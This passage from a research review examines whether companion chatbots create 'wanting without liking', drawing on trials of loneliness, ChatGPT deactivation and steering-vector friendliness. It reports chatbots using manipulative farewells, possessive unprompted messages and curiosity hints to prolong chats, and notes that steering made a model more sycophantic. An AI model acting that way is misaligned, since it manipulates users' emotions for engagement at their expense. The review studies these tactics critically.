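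Affectionate messages may also prolong chats in ordinary use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people enjoying a romance would probably talk longer anyway. Either the user or the chatbot could also have written the message.

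### Whether people would leave the app

Some participants in the first experiment complained about Jessie on Reddit, calling the farewell "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive". This led the researchers to test whether such replies might drive users away. They showed 1,137 other people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

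After a neutral goodbye, the average was 46. It rose to 74 when the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, to 70 when it pleaded that it needed them, and to 60 when it pressed for an answer. Suggesting that the user was leaving too soon (48) or hinting that they would miss something (43) had no clear effect. People's intention to warn others about the app followed the same pattern. These participants only read a few lines and imagined using the app, so the results do not show how many real users would leave or how those who stayed with Jessie felt about it.

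De Freitas said in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses this kind of hint. People in the imagined-app experiment did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but this did not make them more likely to want to leave. However, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a newer summary of the research, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they suspect manipulation.

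A company that dropped the tactics users complain about would therefore keep the most effective tactic, the hint. If it judged its replies by time spent and complaints, the hint would look successful on both measures, even though it did not increase expected enjoyment.

### Messages that arrive first

A message that starts a new conversation matters more to a company than a hint that adds 82 seconds to an existing one. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labeling firm, on chatbots that message users first. The aim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), was to bring users back and retain them. In a sample message quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a film-loving character wishes the user "a harmonious day" and asks about new soundtracks.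 Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages. According to The Decoder, a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up.

Romantic companions can be more insistent. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed was visiting her boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. She did not like them. Another participant recognized that her companion's occasional messages were partly the platform's way of nudging her to chat, but she still thought the companion might be afraid of being ignored.

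Dating apps used a similar method before companion chatbots did. Chen and Hiniker describe "someone likes you" notifications that encouraged people to return or buy a subscription. Match Group, a dating company that used such notifications, is now under a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures.

A notification could act as a cue for regular users, because earlier ones have led to conversations they enjoyed. The urge to respond might be stronger when they are stressed. Meta's five-message rule protects strangers from unwanted contact, but it also directs the messages at people who have already used the chatbot, and they are more likely to feel that urge.

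There is little evidence on how well these messages work. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied Lita, a companion chatbot that could start conversations with nine of their colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Over about a month, people answered 22.4% of its unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of its ordinary replies. A gap is expected, because someone who receives an ordinary reply is already in a conversation. The study had no comparison group without unprompted messages, so it cannot show whether those messages increased overall use. The colleagues were also not very attached to Lita. Their answers to whether they would miss talking to it averaged only 24% of the way up the scale.

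Even if notifications reliably brought more users back, that would not be enough to show incentive salience, because a notification can also remind someone of a chat they meant to continue, make them curious or contain a question that seems rude to ignore. Timing could help separate these explanations. A cue-triggered urge should fade quickly, as it did in Wyvell's rats, so a reply an hour later is more likely to come from a reminder or a deliberate choice. Comparing a blank notification with one that contains a question would also help, since only the question calls for a polite answer.

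One man in Chen and Hiniker's study described something like cue-triggered wanting. He had wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid, but its characters could wave and move their mouths as they spoke, which made him feel he needed to get back on. He also had an ordinary reason to return. He is autistic, and he felt that talking about his family with a companion that claimed to be autistic too helped his mental health and was worth $40.

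## Heavy ChatGPT and companion use: does it bring any benefit?

Someone who keeps returning to a chatbot without much enjoying it may still benefit from it, as the Kindroid user believed he did. Researchers looking for such benefits have mainly measured loneliness and well-being. A single conversation can make people feel less lonely, but longer studies have not found clear evidence of a lasting benefit, and the heaviest users often report more problems than others. It is hard to tell how much heavy use makes people lonelier and how much lonely people simply chat more.

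### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of ChatGPT users. In the larger one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

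Power users showed more of every emotional sign, but among about 6,000 who chatted mostly in English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers for these signs in less than 1% of their conversations. A small number triggered them in more than half. Over time the signs mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased in a minority of users. The classifiers recorded what people talked about, not how strongly they wanted to talk.

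The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey. Both groups said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations, power users slightly more so. Power users were also slightly more likely to call it a friend, though few people in either group did. These answers are weak evidence of benefit, because respondents chose to take part and people can feel helped by something that doesn't change their lives.

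### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial that asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), an impersonal topic each day (such as how historical events shaped technology) or anything they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

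The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4, is how isolated a person feels.
- **Socializing**, from 0 to 5, is how much contact a person has with family and friends.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it.
- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, covers excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

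Participants also reported how they felt after each day's chat, which comes close to measuring liking, but these ratings were not among the main outcomes.

The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score, age and gender. The comparisons of voices and topics also adjust for time spent chatting. A dash means Fang and colleagues reported no significant difference.

| Comparison | Who decided? | Loneliness | Socializing | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
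|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | researchers, at random | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | researchers, at random | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against free choice | researchers, at random | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | participants | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between voices and topics are about a tenth of a point or less. The typical participant was also not very dependent on the chatbot, scoring 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

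Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are weakened because Fang and colleagues compared people who spent equal time chatting, although the assigned version affected how long people chatted. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but keener than most of the text group, so comparing six-minute users across the groups brings back the kind of difference that random assignment is meant to remove. The voices may have reduced dependence slightly, but we can't conclude that from the adjusted figures, nor can we tell from them whether extra minutes with the engaging voice did people any good.

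Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly across the whole trial (−0.02 each). Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot. The trial can therefore compare versions of ChatGPT, but it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it.

### Do lonely people just chat more?

Participants in the trial chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, and people who choose to chat longer may differ in other ways. So the trial's last comparison doesn't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, though news reports could easily say it does.

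Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Of 100 people, 50 are lonely and score 3 on the four-point scale, and 50 are less lonely and score 2. Thirty of the lonely people and ten of the others become heavy users. The heavy users' average score is then (30 × 3 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 2.75, and the light users' average is (20 × 3 + 40 × 2) / 60 = 2.33. Heavy users are 0.42 points lonelier only because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users.

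The chatbot could look harmful even if it helped. If it lowered every heavy user's score by 0.2, their average would be 2.55, still above the light users' average of 2.33.

Fang and colleagues dealt with the simplest version of this problem by adjusting for loneliness at the start, which compares people who began equally lonely. Their data also suggest that starting differences were not the main reason for the pattern. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialized less at the start used the chatbot more, but the correlation was only −0.09, weaker than the −0.22 correlation between time spent chatting and the change in socializing.

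But adjusting for the starting score cannot account for what happens later. A person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier, see fewer friends and spend more time with the chatbot, all because of the breakup. Shyness could also lead someone to use a chatbot more and make it harder for them to keep up friendships over the month. Time spent chatting may still have caused some of the decline in socializing, but researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to find out how much.

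It is also unclear how far the findings apply to compulsive users. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, while one teenager on Reddit had spent more than ten hours a day on Character.AI. About 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

### Companion users and well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a group closer to the people this section is about. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

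Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favorite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who used it just as intensely for other reasons.

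Zhang and colleagues report that this gap was larger among more intense users. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, well-being was 0.30 points higher among people who used the app for other reasons, but practically no different among companion users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap was therefore larger almost entirely because well-being was higher among intense non-companion users.

Besides time, the measure of intensity includes emotional connection to chatbots and how much they are part of a person's daily routine, so people who like the app may score higher. In the smaller group who had shared their chats, intensity no longer predicted well-being, but companionship still did.

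Reverse causation is a serious possibility here too, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, on which people with few friends would tend to score lower even without using the app. In a model that included social network size but not intensity of chatbot use, the gap in well-being was 0.22 points, less than half as large.

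The link between well-being and self-disclosure (how much people tell the chatbot about themselves) is also ambiguous. Companion users who disclosed more had lower well-being, but 61% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were presumably distressed before they told the chatbot about it.

Stanford's (2026) summary of the research quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That claim goes further than a survey taken at one time can support. The survey is better evidence against the idea that companion chatbots make up for a lack of friends. If they did, using them should have weakened the link between having few friends and low well-being, but the researchers found no such effect.

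### Relief after a chat, loneliness after a year

Experiments that last only minutes tend to produce more favorable results for companions. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review published by an app maker, Moen (2026) reports that people felt less lonely after a brief chat with a companion, and that a conversation with a human helped about as much.

In a two-week experiment, however, students who chatted with a companion ended up no less lonely than those who kept a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues followed nearly 300 students in their first semester. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a companion designed to be warm and supportive, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a private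 journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

These results are consistent if the relief is temporary. For example, a student's loneliness might be 60 out of 100 each evening, fall to 45 after a chat, and return to 60 by the next evening. Over two weeks of nightly chats, a researcher who asks before and after each chat will record relief 14 times, while one who asks only before the first and last chats will record no change. Texting a stranger can have a more lasting effect because the stranger may become a friend.

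The student experiment does not show that companions fail everyone. The researchers assigned the chatbots, and students who would never have sought one out may benefit less than people who did. New students are also surrounded by potential friends their own age, unlike some lonely people.

Moen also describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier later, and people who were lonelier tended to use them more later. Unlike a single survey, following people over time shows which change came first, but it does not prove that either caused the other. Losing a job, for example, could increase chatbot use within days and loneliness over several months.

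If both effects are real, they could form a loop in which a lonely person chats for relief, sees friends less, becomes lonelier and has more reason to chat. Some Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey reported both less loneliness and more social withdrawal. This loop could look like incentive sensitization, since use would rise while the person became no happier. But the desire to chat would grow because the person was lonelier, so relieving the loneliness in some other way should reduce that desire.

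### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Taking a chatbot away may be the best way to learn whether people benefit from it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to avoid AI assistants. A randomly chosen group had to avoid them for two weeks, and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected any messages people sent on ChatGPT from other devices.

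People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw more people in person (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Because the participants who stopped were chosen at random, this is evidence that using AI can itself increase loneliness. The effect may not depend on confiding in the chatbot, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that during the break they had asked family members for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Asking ChatGPT may therefore replace conversations people would otherwise have had with someone else.

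The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those assigned to the long break. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference.

The break reduced loneliness as much in people who spent little time on ChatGPT each day as in those who spent a lot. This is some evidence against the idea that each additional hour does additional harm, although the study excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. The break had more effect on people who had held an account for longer.

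People who stopped using ChatGPT did not feel worse, which is evidence against the idea that people kept using it because it made them happier. It may still have practical benefits. The researchers measured how long people worked, but not how much they got done or how good their work was. For someone who uses ChatGPT to write reports, the main benefit may be a better report.

After the break, the people who took it reported using AI much less than the comparison group did. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was not significant. There is therefore little evidence that the break weakened the habit, whereas people paid to take a break from Facebook used the app less for weeks afterward.

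### What people would accept to give it up

Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which left out anyone who valued it more. Other researchers have studied that value directly. Collis, an economist, describes an approach in which each person chooses once between keeping a product and giving it up for a stated sum. Researchers vary the sum to estimate how many people would give the product up at each price. If they carry out some of the choices for real, people have a reason to answer honestly.

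*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper based on representative samples of American adults, reports how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median rose from $3.40 in July 2025 to $11.40 in March 2026, and the mean rose from $98 to $124.50.

A mean 11 times the median implies that a few people would demand a great deal. If nine people in ten asked for $11.40, the tenth would have to ask for about $1,142 to produce that mean. Some may need AI for their jobs and others may be strongly attached to a chatbot, but the price alone doesn't show which. The question in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* also covers all AI tools at once, so the answers don't show what a particular companion is worth to its user.

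As with Facebook, these prices measure decision utility. A high price for a chatbot could reflect real usefulness, an exaggerated expectation or an urge that exceeds both.

### A paid break from a companion

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they paid companion app users to stop, or asked how much money users would want in order to stop. Such an experiment could help separate these explanations if it lasted well beyond the first few days of missing the companion. If those who stopped were still lonelier a month later than similar users who kept their companions, the companions had probably been helping.

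If participants were no worse off after a month without the companion, the researchers would need to know what they had expected. Before the break, they could ask people how much they enjoyed their chats, how strong their urges were and how bad they thought the month would be. They could also ask, both before and after the break, how much people would have to be paid to give up the companion for another month. Someone who had dreaded the break but afterwards wanted much less money for another one had probably overestimated the companion's value. Someone who expected little from the chats, was fine without them and still demanded a lot of money would be a much better candidate for wanting without liking.

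The most informative participants would also be the hardest to study. Those most attached to a companion may refuse any reasonable payment to stop using it, and taking a chatbot away from someone who relies on it when suicidal could be dangerous. Researchers could offer some participants larger payments and others shorter breaks, but they would probably still have to leave out some of the heaviest users.

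## A month-long trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

Researchers have yet to try such a paid break, but a team from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked both wanting and liking in the same chatbot users for a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave about 2,000 people chatbots that tried to befriend them to varying degrees. The friendlier chatbots lost some of their appeal over the month while signs of attachment grew, which the researchers interpret as wanting and liking decoupling. Their evidence on liking is good, but their evidence on wanting is mostly sadness at parting and intentions for the future, which are not the same as an urge to open an app.

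### How to make a chatbot friendlier

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and alter. Each layer of such a model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to change the model's behavior. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31:

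steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. If an activation is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.3, the activation becomes 1.1 when λ is +1, 0.95 when λ is +0.5, and 0.5 when λ is −1. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At positive strengths the chatbot was relationship-seeking, meaning it joked, expressed a personality and emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and revealed more about itself, as a friend might. At negative strengths it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama.

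To find the right vector, the researchers had three language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a warm reply and a cold one. Let W be the natural logarithm of the factor by which applying the vector changes the probability of the warm reply, and let C be the same for the cold reply. Training adjusts the vector so that W − C goes up when the vector is added and down when it is subtracted. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, W is 0.69, C is −0.69 and W − C is about 1.39.

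Instructing the chatbot to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of such instructions. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the friendliness of instructed models by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Steered models changed by less than 0.25 points, though the steering was stronger in this test than in the trial. Because ordinary Llama changed as easily as the instructed models, the researchers left a steering strength of 0 out of their main comparison and compared the two positive strengths with the two negative ones.

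A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed almost as coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Sycophancy could therefore explain some of the effects that the trial attributes to relationship-seeking.

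Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate the friendliness of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Ratings rose over the period, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama with a λ of 0.27. The trial's moderately friendly version was therefore somewhat friendlier than the chatbots most people were using at the time.

### The two trials

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, selected to resemble the UK population, talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British political issues, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. About 89% of participants finished.

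In the second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to a chatbot once and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within either one.

A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. The results therefore describe how a month of short conversations affects the general public rather than typical companion users.

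The paper came out in December 2025. A revision in early 2026 slightly changed some figures, including the size of the main trial, originally 2,026 participants.

### Liking: an early advantage that shrank

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.4 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones for engagingness and 7.4 higher for likeability. The gap in engagingness fell from 11 points after the first session to 4 after the twentieth.

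This happened partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and partly because they came to enjoy the cold ones more. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 points for the cold ones. Over the 19 sessions after the first, that adds up to a loss of about 3.2 points and a gain of about 3.6. The loss was small on a 100-point scale, and the gain for the cold chatbots made up more than half of the change.

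People rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between them changed little over the month. So the friendly versions seem to have lost some of their appeal without becoming less useful in people's eyes.

Emotional topics similarly made the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging than political topics did in the first session, but this advantage disappeared when averaged over the month. People also found the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful when they discussed emotional topics. Giving it access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a separate study, found that people in every group considered the chatbot more useful over time, and that personalization did not affect how quickly this happened.

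The "likeable" rating comes close to measuring liking, but the "engaging" rating is less suitable, because a heated argument can be engaging without being pleasant. People also gave the ratings after each conversation, so the ratings measure remembered utility, though the memory was only a few minutes old. The researchers came closer to measuring experienced utility by asking people about their mood immediately before and after each chat. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood by 2.9 points more than the others did, and this benefit also shrank over the month. The measures agree well enough to support the conclusion that the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots faded.

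### Wanting: sadness, intentions and goodbyes

Kirk and colleagues used several measures of attachment. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | What participants reported or did | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Perceived understanding | felt connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 points |
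| Reliance | wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, followed its advice or used its information | +2.7 points |
| Self-disclosure | felt comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Future companionship | wanted to seek company or emotional support from AI in future | +5.8 points |
| Goodbye | chose to say goodbye at the end of the study | not significant |

The main measure was separation distress, which participants rated once a week. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for friendlier ones. For example, the gap between versions with a λ of −0.5 and +0.5 widened by about 0.6 points a week. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

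Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with friendlier chatbots. Kirk and colleagues emphasize this decline. They note that excitement also fades in good human relationships, but the people in them come to understand each other better. Their participants grew more attached to a chatbot while feeling less understood by it. However, half of the participants had a chatbot that could not remember them between days, which may have contributed to the decline. The researchers found that memory improved some measures of the relationship over time.

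To measure future intentions, the researchers asked people before and after the month how much they wanted to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI. After adjustment for the first answer, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 5.83 points higher than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Emotional topics raised the score by 7.37 points compared with political ones. In the single-session trial, neither friendliness nor topic had a significant effect a month later, so one short conversation was apparently not enough to change people's intentions.

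The only behavioral measure of attachment was whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot. At the end of the study, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned them nothing. About 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who didn't.

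But people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones (p = 0.389). The rate was highest for moderately friendly chatbots but also high for the coldest ones, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how the coldest ones would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

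In the month-long trial, 44% of people said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. The paper describes this as twice as likely, which is true of the odds (0.78 against 0.39), but the share was only about 1.6 times as high. A month of contact may have made people more attached, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed.

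### Moderate friendliness worked best

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a λ of +0.5. At +1, where the chatbot showed the most emotion and made the most claims of lived experience, people liked it less and were less attached to it than at +0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. They also point out that addictions usually get stronger as the dose increases, whereas very friendly chatbots seem to put people off.

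The trial included only two friendly versions, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5. Still, a company that tried to increase attachment by making its chatbot more and more affectionate might eventually reduce it. The typical 2025 chatbot, at about 0.27, had not reached that point.

Liking and attachment both fell when the chatbot became too friendly. If friendliness increased wanting independently of liking, people might have been most reluctant to give up the friendliest version, even though they enjoyed it less.

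### No gain in emotional or social health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connections. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. Relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve either score compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The estimated differences were −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.05 for social health.

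The confidence interval for social health runs from −0.04 to 0.13, which excludes a large benefit but not a small one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and an effect of that size in either direction is hard to detect even with 2,000 people. Comparing friendly with cold chatbots also can't show whether using either is better than using no chatbot.

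People who discussed emotional issues with a chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (−0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had chatted only once, those who discussed politics had improved by 0.16 standard deviations, while those who discussed emotional issues had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations as an opportunity cost rather than a direct harm. The comparison between topics is the stronger evidence because it was randomized. The apparent benefit of discussing politics comes from comparing the two trials, so it could partly reflect who joined each one.

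The relationship-seeking chatbots changed people's beliefs more than their health. On average, participants still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but the relationship-seeking versions moved them 14.5 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale. These versions also made people 11 points more likely to feel that AI seems conscious and about 5 points more inclined to believe that it is. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, and perhaps as conscious, has a reason to be sad when its servers shut down, even if they felt little urge to talk to it.

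### The four profiles

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. To find them, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in liking from the daily ratings of engagingness and likeability, and their trend in wanting from the weekly ratings of separation distress. They then sorted people into four profiles by whether each trend went up or down.

In the revised paper, 23.0% of participants had rising wanting and falling liking, a profile the researchers call "decoupled dependency". (The 23.4% mentioned earlier comes from the first version.)

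The method does not factor in the size of a change. Someone whose liking fell by half a point over the month while their sadness rose by half a point would count as showing decoupled dependency, just like someone who came to dread every chat but was distraught at losing the chatbot. Trends in sadness also rest on only four ratings. If a person rated their sadness at 30 in each of the first three weeks and at 45 in the last, a straight line fitted to the ratings would rise by 4.5 points a week. That person would count as wanting the chatbot more and more, although their sadness rose only in the last week, when they were about to lose it.

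The researchers' statistical model also pulls each person's trend toward the average, which is good practice for estimating a trend because a few ratings from one person are unreliable. But average sadness rose, so the model would give a slightly rising trend even to a person whose own answers showed none, and the profile would count that person as wanting the chatbot more.

Kirk and colleagues also calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

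number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected when exposed − share affected when not exposed)

In the revised version, for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would be expected to show the decoupled profile, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. In the first version, the corresponding figure was 20 for this comparison, 28 for emotional compared with political topics, and 12 for a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics together.

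The word "harm" is misleading here because the profile describes the direction of two trends, not an injury. The first version's figures also imply that about 26% of people with friendly chatbots showed the profile, compared with about 21% of people with chatbots designed to avoid a relationship. Most people with the decoupled profile would therefore probably have shown it whichever chatbot they used.

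### A check on the 23%

The published shares imply that 41.1% of participants came to like the chatbot less and that 68.2% came to want it more, as measured by sadness. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would show both, which is more than the 23.0% who did. The calculation is this report's own and does not appear in the paper. The table repeats it for each profile.

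| Liking | Wanting | Actual share | Share expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| rose | fell | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The decoupled group is smaller than chance would predict, and the two groups in which wanting and liking moved together are larger. Wanting rose in 77% of the people whose liking rose and in 56% of those whose liking fell. The first version of the paper gave slightly different shares (44.8%, 19.1%, 12.7% and 23.4%, in the order of the table), which lead to the same conclusion.

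Wanting and liking therefore still tended to move together. The result does not rule out real decoupling in some of the 23.0%, but the size of the group is not evidence for it. When sadness rises in two-thirds of people and liking falls in two-fifths, many will experience both even if the two changes are unrelated.

The profiles could also miss people whom Robinson and Berridge might consider sensitized, such as someone whose liking rose a little while their wanting rose a lot. Kirk and colleagues partly address this by subtracting each person's liking trend from their wanting trend. The difference was clearly larger among people with friendly chatbots, emotional topics or both. But the wanting trend is based on sadness, so this analysis has the same weakness as the profiles.

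### Is this wanting without liking?

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk given the day the paper appeared, Gausen, a colleague of the researchers at the AI Security Institute, sums up the result as "liking decreases while wanting increases". She adds that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Both statements go beyond the data, because the researchers recorded what people said they wanted to do in future, not what they went on to do, and liking rose over the month in most participants.

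The larger problem is that sadness at an ending is different from incentive salience, the cue-triggered pull toward a reward. A person can be sad on the last day of a holiday without having felt any urge to go on it, and a smoker can crave a cigarette without being sad when it is finished. Sadness may be a sign of liking, since people are usually sorry to lose things they enjoy. The question about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions comes closer to measuring an urge, but the researchers combined it with questions about following the chatbot's advice and using its information. They did not ask people before each session how strongly they wanted to start.

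The researchers also could not see who would have come back unprompted, because they paid participants to talk every weekday. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, participants were free to carry on afterwards. Four weeks later, only 6 of 65 were still using the chatbot, compared with 26 of 65 still playing the word games. That study used a different chatbot, but the result suggests that a few weeks of assigned conversations leave most people with little desire to continue.

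An ordinary explanation for the greater desire for future AI companionship is also that people had used a chatbot they liked better. They still found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging at the end of the month, by 4 points. The difference in desire for future companionship (5.8 points) was about as large as the average differences in engagingness (5.4) and likeability (7.4).

People may also have learned what a chatbot can do. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI often exceeds people's expectations, so they think better of it and prefer it in future. That would be a change in predicted utility, and disappointing chats should later reverse it.

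One result looks more like wanting without liking. Participants with worse social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging than others did, yet reported more desire for AI companionship at the end. But this compares different people, and lonely people have a good reason to seek company to relieve their distress, even if they do not much enjoy what is available.

Heavy users of AI also reported 11.4 points more separation distress and 19.9 points more desire for future AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used it. Experience with AI might have strengthened their attachment, or people easily drawn to chatbots may have become heavy users.

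A repeat of the trial could ask participants to rate their urge to chat. It could also leave the chatbot available for a few weeks after the payments stopped, to see whether people whose liking had fallen still came back. A quicker check would be to reanalyze the existing distress ratings without the final week, to see whether attachment had been growing before people faced losing the chatbot.

### The researchers' own cautions, and related studies

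Kirk and colleagues are more cautious than the talk. They call their findings "early signals" and say that researchers still need to compare chatbot use with clinical signs of dependence. They found no explicit harm from friendly chatbots, and think any damage is more likely to come from chats crowding out healthier activities. They note that Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and that the emotional conversations in their study were meant to resemble everyday use of a general chatbot, not treatment by one designed for therapy. They also say that vulnerable users could react much worse than the general public.

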